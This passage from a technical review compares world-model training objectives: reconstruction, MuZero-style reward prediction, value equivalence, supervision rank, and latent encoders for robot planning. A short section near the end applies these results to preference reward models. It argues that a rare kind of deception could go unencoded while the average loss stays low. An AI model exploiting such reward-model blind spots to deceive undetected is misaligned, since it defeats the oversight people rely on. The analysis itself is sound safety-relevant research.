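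The pattern was not uniform. On a simulated walking robot, R2-Dreamer transferred well to new tasks when its input was a list of joint positions and speeds. When the input was camera images, reconstruction worked particularly well with curiosity. A simple argument about wasted pixels would predict the opposite, since only the images have a background to waste capacity on. In Craftax, agents that explored by learning distinguishable skills did better without reconstruction.

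The missing rewards may explain part of the difference from the earlier results. R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-CDP both normally let task rewards shape the latent, which gives them some protection against learning predictable but useless features. Without rewards, methods like these lose that protection, while reconstruction still has to account for everything visible. This is only a guess, because Keller and colleagues compared complete training strategies whose predictors and loss weights also differed. Their test environments also had no deliberately distracting backgrounds.

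### Keeping reconstruction but aiming it

Moving backgrounds cause the trouble the arithmetic predicts. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) tested DreamerV3 on six control tasks, first with the usual static backgrounds and then with a new photograph behind the robot at every time step. They compared it with TaskSense, a modified version that reconstructs only selected parts of the image. The table gives average returns (higher is better).

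| Task | DreamerV3, static | TaskSense, static | DreamerV3, changing | TaskSense, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 849 | 865 | 125 | 140 |
| Cheetah Run | 885 | 755 | 267 | 402 |
| Hopper Hop | 266 | 221 | 1 | 2 |
| Walker Stand | 977 | 977 | 966 | 972 |
| Walker Walk | 963 | 959 | 738 | 894 |
| Walker Run | 724 | 474 | 286 | 531 |
| Average | 777 | 708 | 397 | 490 |

Changing the background roughly halved DreamerV3's average score, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Standing still was almost as easy as before, while swinging up and balancing a thin pole on a cart became nearly impossible. An agent can learn to stand from a rough estimate of its posture, but the pole task requires knowing where the pole is at each moment.

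TaskSense divides the image into an 8×8 grid and uses the model's memory to set how much of each square a filter lets through. The encoder receives the filtered image, and the decoder only has to reproduce that. One extra loss penalizes the filter for how much it lets through. Another trains the model to predict the agent's last action from the change between two frames, which forces the filter to keep the parts that move in response to the agent. On Cheetah Run, the filter learned to pick out the legs.

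TaskSense helped with changing backgrounds, but both it and DreamerV3 failed at the cartpole and hopper tasks. Islam and Huber describe TaskSense as matching DreamerV3 on static backgrounds, but its return on Walker Run was 474, compared with 724 for DreamerV3. In ablations on two tasks, going back to reconstructing the full image reduced performance less than removing the action loss or the randomness in the filter. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from choosing what enters the encoder and less from changing what the decoder must reconstruct.

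The action loss also builds in an assumption about relevance, because it favours features that reveal the agent's own movements. Islam and Huber acknowledge that these may differ from the features that matter for long-term reward. A pedestrian's position is little help in inferring how a driver has just turned the wheel, so this loss alone does little to make the filter keep information about the pedestrian.

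*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) lets a person point out what matters when training latent action models, which learn from videos that carry no record of the actions taken. One network compares two frames and summarises the change as a short "latent action". Another uses the first frame and this summary to reconstruct the second. If only the agent moves, the summary has to describe its action, but if the background moves too, the summary also describes that movement. Linear versions of these models behave like principal component analysis on the differences between frames, so they keep the largest changes whatever causes them.

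Their method, MaskLAM, multiplies the reconstruction error by a mask M that is 1 on the agent's pixels and 0 elsewhere:

‖M ⊙ (x̂ − x)‖² / (number of pixels in M)

Here x is the real next frame, x̂ is the prediction, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Someone draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and an existing segmentation model, SAM 2.1, produces the masks for the whole video. The networks still receive the complete frames, so they can use other objects as context. But reproducing the background no longer lowers the loss.

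Fechner and colleagues then trained controllers on the latent actions, using a small amount of labelled data to translate them into real actions. On four tasks with moving backgrounds, camera shake and changing colours, the standard method reached 8% of an expert's return and MaskLAM reached 36%. A method that used real action labels during the first stage of training reached 57%. Without these distractions, the standard method reached 24% and MaskLAM 49%, so focusing the loss can help even when the scene has no distractions.

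On ten robot-arm tasks with moving backgrounds, exact masks from the simulator raised success from 64% to 84% of the expert's rate. Without distractions, the standard method did slightly better, at 85% against 83%. The mask plays the same role as the weight w on the warning light. It works very well once someone knows what to protect, but a cup that the robot is about to knock over lies outside the mask, so the loss does not penalize inaccurate predictions of it.

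### Which conditions favour reconstruction

Reconstruction works best when the background stays still, the important objects account for a fair share of what changes, and rewards are too rare to provide much training signal. Many popular benchmarks meet these conditions, which is probably part of why Dreamer looks so strong. For tiny objects, a latent-space loss that ignores scale works better, as long as no image alteration destroys them. When backgrounds are busy, reconstruction has to be combined with a way to filter out irrelevant detail.

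However, the evidence on moving backgrounds is weaker than it looks. TaskSense's main comparison is only with DreamerV3, and R2-Dreamer leaves moving backgrounds to future work. Hauri and Zenke report that MuDreamer outperformed Dreamer with natural backgrounds, but MuDreamer scored half as much as Dreamer on Crafter. A useful experiment would compare reconstruction, R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-CDP on tasks that combine small objects with moving backgrounds, with and without reward gradients.

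Game scores also cannot measure one possible advantage of reconstruction. A bystander who has no effect on the score still changes the pixels, so a reconstruction loss puts some pressure on the encoder to represent the bystander, especially one who is large in the frame. An agent that drops the bystander from its latent would lose no points on any benchmark in these comparisons, and could even benefit from the freed space.

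## Reward-trained world models: a single reward keeps only what it asks about

A world model trained to predict only reward, rather than images, isn't trained to store background detail in its latent. When Hafner and colleagues blocked Dreamer's image gradients, its latent learned almost nothing from rewards alone. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns much more from this kind of training. Its results show that strong play does not require reconstruction, and later studies have examined what its model leaves out.

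### How MuZero learns

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) built MuZero from three networks. The first encodes the recent frames or board positions as a latent. The second takes a latent and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent. The third takes any latent and predicts the expected return and the probability of each move. To choose a move, MuZero uses these networks to simulate many continuations, and focuses most of its simulations on the promising ones.

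Training compares the model's predictions with what happened over the next five steps of a recorded game. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss adds up

ℓ(u, r) + ℓ(G, v) + ℓ(π, p)

over those steps, where ℓ is an error measure. The model's predictions are the reward r, the expected return v and the move probabilities p. The targets are the reward u that the agent received, an estimate G of the return based on later rewards (in board games, the final result), and the share π of simulations that the search gave to each move. Nothing in the loss refers to the image, and Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the latent as having "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

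MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero had to learn them. Its median score across 57 Atari games was about 20 times that of human testers. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with a perfect simulator, even when MuZero had 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, the benefit of search levelled off after about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues thought this might be because the model was less accurate.

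In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder to MuZero and recovered accurate pictures of Go boards from its latent states. Go may suit this kind of training because any stone can decide the game, so a model that predicts the winner has to track most of the board. In the Atari game Breakout, the decoded frames lacked the ball, and in Ms. Pac-Man the ghosts were blurry, but adding the decoder had little overall effect on how well the agents played. The decoder also helped to train the latent states, so those of an ordinary MuZero may hold less information. But the latent state may contain the ball even when the decoder doesn't draw it, because a pixel loss puts little weight on such a small object.

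### The value equivalence principle

The theory behind this approach comes from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a model with limited capacity should be accurate only about what the planner will use. Planners of this kind repeatedly apply the Bellman update, which estimates how good a state s is from the immediate reward and an estimate v of how good the next state s′ is:

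T_π v(s) = average of r + γ v(s′)

The average is over the actions chosen by a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) and the states that may follow. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a building's exit, and rooms A and B are both five steps away. With γ = 0.9, both rooms have an expected return of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A model that predicts a door leads to A when it leads to B gives the same value update as a correct model, so it is value equivalent for this value function. If someone is asleep in room B, the model is wrong about something people care about, but the error cannot affect the robot's plan for reaching the exit.

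A second function that equals 1 in rooms with a person and 0 elsewhere would rule this model out. Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. When there are n possible states, an unknown transition consists of n probabilities, and each function gives one linear equation for them. That equation is redundant if the function is a weighted sum of functions already in the set. If the policies together cover every action and there are n linearly independent functions, only the true model remains.

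Grimm and colleagues also prove that fitting the observed transitions as closely as possible can miss an exactly value-equivalent model, even when the network could represent it. In small tasks such as navigating four rooms and balancing a pole, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions. The advantage was especially clear when the models had little capacity. The autoencoder that drops the warning light has the same problem, and specifying what the model must get right solves both.

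MuZero's loss only approximates the principle. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show that losses of this type, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model and expected returns, and they propose corrections.

### Policies unlike those in training

MuZero learns from games it played itself, so its model trains mostly on moves that its current policy is likely to choose. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how well the model predicts the rewards from other moves. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned.

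Even for the agent's own policy, the model's predictions got worse over longer horizons, though they were nearly perfect one or two steps ahead. To test unfamiliar behaviour, the researchers tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and four in the other two. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, which limits their use in finding such policies.

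MuZero's search normally starts from moves to which its policy network assigns high probability. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and estimated outcomes by simulating random moves, search with the learned model failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. It worked somewhat in the pole task, but much less well than search with the true simulator. The policy network therefore also seems to keep the search in regions where the model is accurate.

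The study covers three fairly simple, deterministic environments and does not include a model trained by reconstruction. Any learned model tends to become less accurate away from its training data, so these errors may not be specific to reward training. He et al. suggest that reconstruction might generalise better from limited data because it supplies more information per frame, but they did not test this.

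Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) had already tested something similar in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They trained MuZero with and without an extra loss on 500 levels of each Procgen game, then tested it on new levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, MuZero scored 0.50 on its own, 0.57 with a reconstruction loss, 0.63 with a contrastive loss and 0.64 with a loss for predicting its own future latents. The reconstruction loss included a term for the worst-predicted pixel, to stop the decoder from concentrating on the easy parts of the image.

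The researchers also trained a separate decoder on ordinary MuZero latents without letting it change them. In the game Chaser, the decoder could recover the character's precise position in the current frame but not five steps ahead, while the model trained with reconstruction kept track of it. The character's position clearly matters for the score, so rewards were apparently too weak a signal for MuZero to learn even the parts of the game that affect them.

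Reconstruction did not help when the task changed. After training on 45 robot-arm tasks, MuZero attempted new tasks without practice. It succeeded in 17.7% of attempts without reconstruction and 18.5% with it. When it had trained on ten tasks, the rates were 26.5% and 25.0%. Anand and colleagues suggest that a model trained on task rewards may emphasise features specific to those tasks. They also point out that an agent facing a new task has to discover what earns a reward, and a better model may not help with that.

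### A state with four known parts

In games, it is hard to say exactly what a latent should contain. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, avoided this problem with an artificial environment whose relevant state is four slowly changing numbers. A fixed formula combines these numbers with a distractor that varies much more to produce a 64×64 image. A linear probe on the image can recover the four numbers with an R² of about 0.85, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. So if the numbers are missing from the latent, it is because training left them out.

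The paper separates three questions about a variable. The first is whether it is reachable, meaning that the training signals contain enough information to identify it. The second is whether it is admitted, meaning that a linear probe can recover it from the frozen latent with an accuracy above a set threshold. The third is which signal the model uses when several could have supplied the variable. Only reachable variables can be admitted, but many of them are not.

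The world model was similar to DreamerV3, but Vakalis added a network that predicts a target from the latent z alone. The restriction to z mattered because, when the network also received the memory h, the model used h to predict the target, and z stayed full of information about the distractor. The results below therefore describe only what z contains under this deliberate restriction.

In the first experiment, the target was a single weighted sum of the four numbers, standing in for a reward. The probe recovered the full four-part state with an R² of only 0.10, compared with 0.765 when the target was all four numbers. When the target was a scalar based on the distractor, the probe recovered the distractor from the latent with an R² of 0.874, so the network could learn from scalar targets.

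If the four numbers vary equally and independently, even a perfect copy of one weighted sum would give an R² of only 0.25 for the whole state, so the score of 0.10 should be judged against 0.25 rather than 1. The latent encoded the sum with an R² of 0.487, so the model had learned a fair amount about its target and almost nothing about the rest. The two conditions also used different forms of target and output network, so comparing them does not by itself show that the number of targets made the difference.

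### Counting what a target supplies

A cleaner experiment varied only the number of independent quantities in the target. Write L for the list of state variables, Σ for their covariance matrix, and U for a table of weights, so that the target is Y = UᵀL. Vakalis defines the supervision rank as

rank(UᵀΣU)

which is the number of entries in Y that the others do not already determine linearly. The target L₁ + L₂ has rank one. Adding 2L₁ + 2L₂ to the target leaves the rank at one, while adding L₁ − L₂ raises it to two. If L₁ and L₂ are always equal in the training data, their difference is always zero and the rank stays at one.

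Targets of rank one to four each put as many directions of the state into the latent as their rank. Vakalis counted a direction only if its probe score was clearly higher than with reconstruction alone or with randomly shuffled targets. The pattern was the same with DreamerV3's own network for predicting expected return, although recovery was weaker. The table gives averages over three training runs with that network.

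| Supervision rank | Directions admitted | R² for the whole state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.545 |

In every case the loss was a single number, the sum of the errors on all the targets. The number of independent targets in that sum limited the latent.

Giving a scalar target more weight did not help. Suppose the target is L₁, and L₂ is independent of it. Storing L₂ does not improve the prediction of L₁, so leaving it out adds zero to this part of the loss, whatever the weight. A larger weight only increases the penalty for errors about L₁. In the warning-light example, a larger weight did restore the light, because the engineer put the weight on the feature that was missing.

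The upper limit on the number of admitted directions follows from linear algebra, as long as nothing else puts the remaining directions into the latent. Experiments showed the number reaching this limit, but only in one artificial environment. The count varied slightly between runs, since one run at rank two nearly admitted a direction that its target did not include. The total loss on the targets also grew with their number, but this is unlikely to explain the pattern, given the results of the experiment with extra weight on a scalar.

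### When reconstruction already supplies the state

Supervision rank matters only for variables that the model does not learn some other way. In a second environment, all four state variables were visible in every frame, and a small network could read them almost perfectly from a single image. Reconstruction alone put all four into the latent, so adding rewards contributed no more. An agent with a single scalar reward always earned at least 90% as much as one with the full set of targets.

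A model's memory can also supply variables that the current frame doesn't show. In a variant where a cue appeared early and then vanished, the model remembered the cue even though no training target required it, but the memory faded over time. In another environment, a model trained without rewards learned a fixed property that no single frame revealed, much as a person can judge friction by watching something slide. These results are consistent with Dreamer's success with reconstruction in games.

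It is hard to predict which of two signals a model will use when both can supply the same variable. Vakalis set up a case in which the model could get a variable entirely from individual frames or entirely from how the environment responded to known inputs over time. Vakalis recorded in advance the prediction that the model would use whichever source would raise the loss more if removed. But the model used the frames in every run, even when removing the information over time would have raised the loss more. In a related experiment close to the probe threshold, only 9 of 20 otherwise identical training runs encoded the variable.

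### A coefficient worth 0.3% of the loss

Another of Vakalis's environments contained a variable that training could have identified but didn't. One channel of the input followed a rule of the form

next value = θ × current value + noise

with a coefficient θ that stayed fixed within an episode and changed between episodes. A single frame gives no clue to θ. Multiplying successive values together and averaging over time does, and a linear probe on these products recovered θ with an R² of 0.81.

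Vakalis trained five world models by next-token prediction, in which a model converts its observations into discrete symbols and predicts the next ones. Probes found no usable trace of θ in any part of any model's state at any time tested. One model represented the current frame almost perfectly but had not accumulated the statistic that reveals θ.

A small calculation shows why training put so little pressure on the model to learn θ. Suppose the channel has variance 1, and θ is 0.6 in half the episodes and 0.8 in the rest. A model that always assumes 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.51, while one that knows θ has an error of 0.50. If six other channels have similar errors, knowing θ lowers the total by about 0.3%. The real experiment used cross-entropy instead of squared error, and Vakalis calculated that knowing θ would lower that loss by between 0.32% and 0.35%.

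Adding a network trained to predict θ made θ recoverable from the state again in one of two training runs, with the same architecture, data and number of training steps. A probe recovered it with an R² of 0.78. The model in the other run memorised the coefficients of its training episodes and failed on new episodes until Vakalis gave the new target ten times as much weight, after which the R² was 0.73. More weight helped in this case because the target was θ itself.

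Vakalis ran this exploratory experiment in only one environment, after a planned test had failed to find θ. It still shows that a variable can be missing from a model even when it is present in the data and the model could learn it, because it barely affects the average loss.

A world model can predict changes in the right variables badly even when its latent contains them. In *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, Vakalis (2026) compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, a world model for robot control, on a simulated running task. Errors in predicted reward were small for all five, between 0.028 and 0.091, but errors in the predicted state five steps ahead ranged from 0.28 to 2.62. The largest model had the worst state predictions and earned a return of 0.9, compared with 91.5 for the best. Checking only reward errors could easily have missed this problem. Checking errors in predicted expected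 return would have given a warning, because the largest model's error was more than twice that of any other. The same model performed well on four other tasks.

### How much one reward can reveal

Some recent results suggest that rewards can teach an agent more than Vakalis's first experiment implies. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) studied when an agent's expected returns are enough to work out how its environment behaves. They prove that in a deterministic world with finitely many states, almost any single reward function is enough, because a typical reward function gives each state a different expected return, which identifies the state. The robot looking for the exit is an exception because its reward doesn't distinguish room A from room B.

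The result is weaker in practice than it sounds. Many rewards that people write are exceptions of this kind, because they depend on only a small part of the world. The agent also needs very accurate estimates to tell apart two states with nearly equal expected returns. When actions have random outcomes, the general guarantee needs as many independent goals as there are states. Letcher and colleagues also construct worlds with random outcomes in which no single reward would be enough, even with the expected returns of every possible policy.

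Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained an agent to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four target positions, then recovered the model of the arm's motion implied by the agent's expected returns. This model was highly accurate, even for the speed of the joints, although the rewards depended only on position. Speed determines future position, so an agent that predicts future rewards has to take it into account. Policies trained entirely inside the recovered model were close to optimal at reaching a target speed.

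Letcher and colleagues' experiment does not directly contradict Vakalis's. Their agent received the joint angles and speeds as a short list of numbers, so it did not have to extract them from an image with a distractor. They also used the agent's predictions across many states, whereas Vakalis probed a single latent. And their method would not recover anything that never affects the rewards.

Training on many goals works well in larger systems. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) trained a world model only to predict how close each state is to a wide range of goals taken from recorded behaviour. On 17 datasets that describe the state directly, its average success rate was 63.2%, compared with 32.9% for the strongest comparable baseline. On 13 image datasets, it was 37.6%, compared with 27.5%. The model was far worse at predicting future latents than one trained for that purpose, and forcing it to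 predict them accurately lowered its success rate. Planning therefore does not require accurate predictions of future latents if the model can predict expected return for enough different goals.

*Boosting World Models Learning via Latent-Space Value Alignment* (ICML 2026) combines the two approaches. It keeps reconstruction but adds a term that favours task-relevant features, and adjusts that term's weight during training. The method improved existing agents on Atari games and simulated control tasks.

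### Training on one preference score

Developers often train AI systems on human preferences with a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score for how much people are likely to prefer it. Suppose the score is honesty plus helpfulness. An answer with an honesty of 1 and a helpfulness of 3 then gets the same score as one with an honesty of 3 and a helpfulness of 1. Training a latent from scratch on this score alone does not reward distinguishing the two answers, and more training on the same score would not change that.

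Separate ratings for honesty and helpfulness would have a supervision rank of two only if they sometimes differed. If every honest answer in the training data is also helpful, and every dishonest one unhelpful, the second rating adds no information. Collecting examples that are honest but unhelpful, or helpful but dishonest, may then be more useful than collecting more ratings.

A latent trained on one preference score may still hold more than one feature. Real scores are rarely simple sums, and Vakalis restricts the claim about rank to linear targets because a nonlinear scalar can depend on different variables in different situations. Suppose the score is honesty times helpfulness. Answers rated (2, 3) and (1, 6) both score 6, so a latent that only has to predict the current score could store just the product. But if the next step will raise honesty by 1, the scores become 9 and 12, so a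 model that has to predict future scores must distinguish the two answers. An agent that plans ahead may therefore learn more from a single score than a network that only grades finished answers does.

Reward models also usually start from a language model that has already learned much from text. As in the environment where all four variables were visible, the latent may already encode honesty before preference training. Vakalis suggests that the final latent holds everything that either the original training or the new target supplies, but has not yet tested this. Preference training could instead weaken features that the score does not need.

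The missing coefficient may be the more worrying precedent. If an unusual kind of deception changes the preferred answer in only three of every thousand comparisons, a reward model could fail to account for it and still have a very low average loss. A separate training target for that kind of deception might get the latent to encode it, as the extra network did for θ, but developers would first have to know about it and be able to label examples.

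## Robot planning: sharp predicted video and useful predicted states

A robot can plan by predicting what its camera will record after each movement it might make. Many world models built for this purpose are video generators, and engineers often compare them by how realistic the video looks. Realism may be a poor guide to how well a model works for planning, because a sharp video can show a cup in the wrong place, while a slightly blurred one can still be accurate about everything the robot needs.

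Most of these generators use a network to predict the next latents from the robot's actions, then decode them into video. The latents come from a frozen encoder, usually a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained by reconstruction. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is a good choice by keeping the prediction network fixed and changing the encoder.

### One world model, six encoders

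All the models learned from BridgeV2, a collection of about 60,000 demonstrations by one type of robot arm. The prediction network is a diffusion model, which generates its output by gradually removing noise. In training, the researchers mix the true future latent z with random noise ε in a proportion τ. The network receives the mixture (1 − τ)z + τε, along with two earlier frames and the robot's actions, and its output v has to match the direction from z to ε. The loss is

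average of ‖v − (ε − z)‖²

This measures every error as a distance between latents, so the encoder determines the size of the penalty for each kind of mistake. If moving the gripper by a centimetre barely changes the latent, the network receives only a small penalty for predicting the gripper's position badly.

Three of the encoders learned by reconstruction: the VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, Cosmos, and VA-VAE, whose training also aligns its latents with those of a pretrained vision model. The other three produce what the paper calls semantic features. V-JEPA 2.1 learned by predicting the latents of hidden parts of a video, Web-DINO by matching views of web images, and SigLIP 2 by matching images with text.

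A colour frame of 256×256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. The VAE compresses these to 16,384, while V-JEPA 2.1 expands them to a semantic latent of 262,144. The researchers therefore also tested semantic latents compressed to about a tenth of their length. They compressed them with another autoencoder, which mainly reconstructs the semantic features instead of the pixels.

In the main test, an existing robot-control model called OpenVLA operated inside each world model, with predicted video in place of camera footage. It attempted each of 20 tasks eight times, and an attempt counted as a success if two vision-language models both classified it as successful. The researchers also trained probes on the latents of real frames, one to estimate the robot's action from two successive frames and another to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. The table gives success rates for a small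 and a large version of the prediction network, with results for compressed latents in brackets.

| Encoder | Policy success, small model | Policy success, large model | Correlation with true one-step action | Accuracy on success or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| VA-VAE | 0.18 | – | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Cosmos | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.34 (0.36) | 0.35 (0.39) | 0.83 | 0.91 |
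| Web-DINO | 0.21 (0.30) | 0.33 (0.34) | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.33 (0.33) | 0.36 (0.38) | 0.77 | 0.90 |

In the small model, the semantic encoders' average success rate was 9.8 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 17.7. But the two groups overlapped, since Cosmos did better than uncompressed Web-DINO. The groups differed much more clearly in how well the probe recovered actions.

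The VAE's latents almost certainly contain the arm's position, because its decoder's copies of real frames score 0.94 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 is a perfect match. Yet the probe recovered the arm's movements poorly, even though it was a transformer and could learn nonlinear relationships. The information seems to be in a form that is hard to use, and this may affect the prediction network too. On latents predicted by the small world model, the correlation with the true action was 0.48 for the VAE and 0.78 for V-JEPA 2.1.

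In the small model, semantic latents gave better predicted video than VAE latents by most measures, even though the VAE reproduces real frames well. Structural similarity was about 0.73 with the semantic latents from V-JEPA 2.1 and 0.69 with the VAE.

### Where the advantage shrinks

With the larger prediction network, the VAE now scored best on most measures of image and video quality, including depth error. Its policy success rate matched that of V-JEPA 2.1, and Cosmos had the highest rate, but with standard errors of about 0.04, these rates are too close to rank the encoders. Nilaksh and colleagues think the better images helped OpenVLA, which chooses actions from images. Recovering actions from predicted latents was still much harder with the VAE, which scored 0.51, compared with 0.80 for V-JEPA 2.1. A large network can apparently make up for a less suitable latent space, at least when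 only the predicted video is needed.

The results of a planning test were also more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers searched for the action whose predicted next latent best matched the real one, then measured how far that action was from the true action. With one camera, the error was 0.111 for the VAE and 0.084 for V-JEPA 2.1. After further training with three camera views, the errors fell to 0.047 and 0.056, putting the VAE ahead. The search started at the true action, so the test measured whether the world model led the search away from that action more than whether the search could have found it.

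The encoders also failed in different ways. In the examples the paper shows, reconstruction latents tended to produce convincing pictures containing objects that should not have been there, such as a towel or basket. Semantic latents usually preserved the purpose of the task but made mistakes about geometry and contact, such as a drawer that opened too little. This fits the earlier result that Pixio, which learns from pixels, was better than DINOv3 at estimating distances. A person checking the video might notice a wrong drawer position more easily than a plausible but invented object.

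The success rates depend on unreliable judges. When the large model used compressed SigLIP 2 latents, one judge passed all eight attempts at pouring almonds into a pot and the other passed two. Counting only successes that both judges accepted helps, but 20 tasks is still a small sample. A higher success rate also counts as better, even though an accurate simulator should make OpenVLA fail wherever it would fail on a real robot.

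The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. The semantic encoders have about ten times as many parameters as the reconstruction encoders and were trained on different data. None of the six encoders is a masked autoencoder, the kind of reconstruction model that does best on photographs. The results are a good reason to try semantic encoders in a small robot world model, but they are weaker evidence that reconstruction itself caused the VAE's problems.

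### Surprise at impossible events

Tests of intuitive physics compare predictions in latent space with predictions in pixel space more directly. They borrow a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that should not happen. A model receives two nearly identical videos, one of which shows something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The researchers measure surprise as

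‖predicted future − actual future‖₁

where the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. If the average surprise is greater for the impossible video, the model has passed that pair.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) ran this test on V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They measured surprise between latents for V-JEPA and between pixels for VideoMAEv2. Neither model was trained on the task. V-JEPA passed 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, while VideoMAEv2 did only slightly better than untrained networks, which are close to chance.

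A smaller version of V-JEPA did well on simulated tests of whether objects persist, keep their shape and fall without support, but it was not significantly better than untrained networks on tests of collisions or of whether solid objects can pass through each other. The researchers suspect this is partly because the model processes video at a low frame rate and such interactions are rare in its training videos.

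Training data also had a large effect. V-JEPA scored almost at chance after training only on short clips of hand movements, but exceeded 70% on every IntPhys property after training on 128 hours of instructional video. VideoMAEv2 learned from a different mixture of videos, which may explain some of its poor result. Garrido and colleagues chose the context length that gave each model its best score on each property, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

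The method may also disadvantage pixel prediction in another way. If VideoMAEv2 represents the hidden ball but predicts it as a faint blur, its pixel error will hardly change when the ball fails to appear. A probe could test whether its latents encode the ball. Without that test, the comparison shows only that V-JEPA's prediction errors detect impossible events better, which is still useful for monitoring.

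### When the closest prediction is the wrong plan

A robot that plans in latent space needs more than readable features. A common method gives it a picture of the goal, such as a block in its target position, and encodes the picture as a latent z_goal. The planner draws 300 random sequences of actions, predicts the latent ẑ at the end of each, and keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest

cost = ‖ẑ − z_goal‖

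It then draws new sequences similar to those 30 and repeats the process, often 30 times. It uses no probe, so a feature affects the plan only by contributing to this distance.

Suppose the latent holds two numbers, the block's position in centimetres and ten times the arm's position in centimetres. Plan A puts the block on target but leaves the arm 1 cm from its position in the goal picture, so the distance to the goal latent is 10. Plan B puts the arm in the right place but leaves the block 5 cm from the target, so the distance is 5. The planner chooses B because its distance is smaller, even though a probe could read both positions perfectly from the latent. The same problem made models' measures of picture similarity differ from people's judgments.

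Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, define a latent as aligned with decisions if it ranks plans in the same order as their real outcomes. They also derive a condition that guarantees the right order. Suppose the encoder stretches real distances by a factor of at least m and at most M, and the error in the predicted latent is never more than e. For a plan whose real distance from the goal is d, the cost then lies between md − e and Md + e. A plan at distance d₁ is therefore certain to rank ahead of one at distance d₂ if

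m d₂ > M d₁ + 2e

In the example, m is 1, M is 10 and e is 0. Plan A is 1 cm from the goal, so it is certain to beat only plans more than 10 cm away. The condition gets harder to meet as the search narrows, because the remaining plans have similar outcomes.

The researchers tested this with LeWorldModel (LeWM), a planner that learns to predict its own next latent and uses LeJEPA's extra loss to stop all latents from becoming equal. They trained three versions to push a T-shaped block into place. One had LeWM's usual loss. Another also had to predict the action a from the latents before and after it, with the extra loss

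‖r(z_now, z_next) − a‖²

where r is a small read-out network. The third version, DA-LeWM, had this loss and a similar one for predicting a demonstrator's next action from the current latent and a later one that served as the goal. The planner itself was the same in all three, since the researchers discarded the read-outs after training.

For both the state and the actions, the R² of linear probes differed by at most 0.03 across versions. The table gives the rank correlation between latent cost and real distance from the goal, first for random plans and then for the best 30 plans at the end of the search.

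| Version | Rank agreement, random plans | Rank agreement, best plans | Success after one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.28 | 0.04 | 49.3% |
| With action prediction | 0.42 | −0.09 | 64.0% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.41 | −0.01 | 92.7% |

Success rates varied by 43 points among models with nearly identical probe results, so checking which features are readable would have missed the difference. Rank agreement explains only part of that difference. DA-LeWM and the version with action prediction ranked random plans equally well, but their success rates were 29 points apart. For every version, the latent cost was nearly useless for ranking the best plans.

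The advantage also got smaller with more training. After ten passes, DA-LeWM succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with a published 96% for LeWM. The extra losses may mostly help the model learn useful distances sooner. Wang and colleagues used simulated tasks and trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be luck.

*D-JEPA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the poor ranking of the best plans against each other. A plan whose predicted future is closer to the goal can turn out worse than one whose predicted future is farther away. Liu, Wu and colleagues train the world model on the outcomes of plans the robot has carried out, which gives the latent distance a task-driven target.

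Sometimes the representation is good enough but the planner misuses it. Robots usually carry out only the first part of a plan before planning again, but many planners score the predicted state at the end of the whole plan, which the robot may never reach. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found that scoring the predicted state at the end of that first part fixed planning on two standard tasks, but not on a navigation task designed to be deceptive, where the best latent cost gave 26.5% success. Distance to a goal is a bad guide when the only route first leads away from it. Giving the robot intermediate waypoints raised success to between 78.8% and 92.7%.

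### Moving distractors

Latent prediction can still encode irrelevant objects, although it is often presented as a way to avoid wasting capacity on backgrounds. As in joint-embedding training generally, an encoder can lower its loss by keeping anything that stays predictable from one view to the next. For a world model, the views are successive frames, and an irrelevant object moving at constant speed is very predictable.

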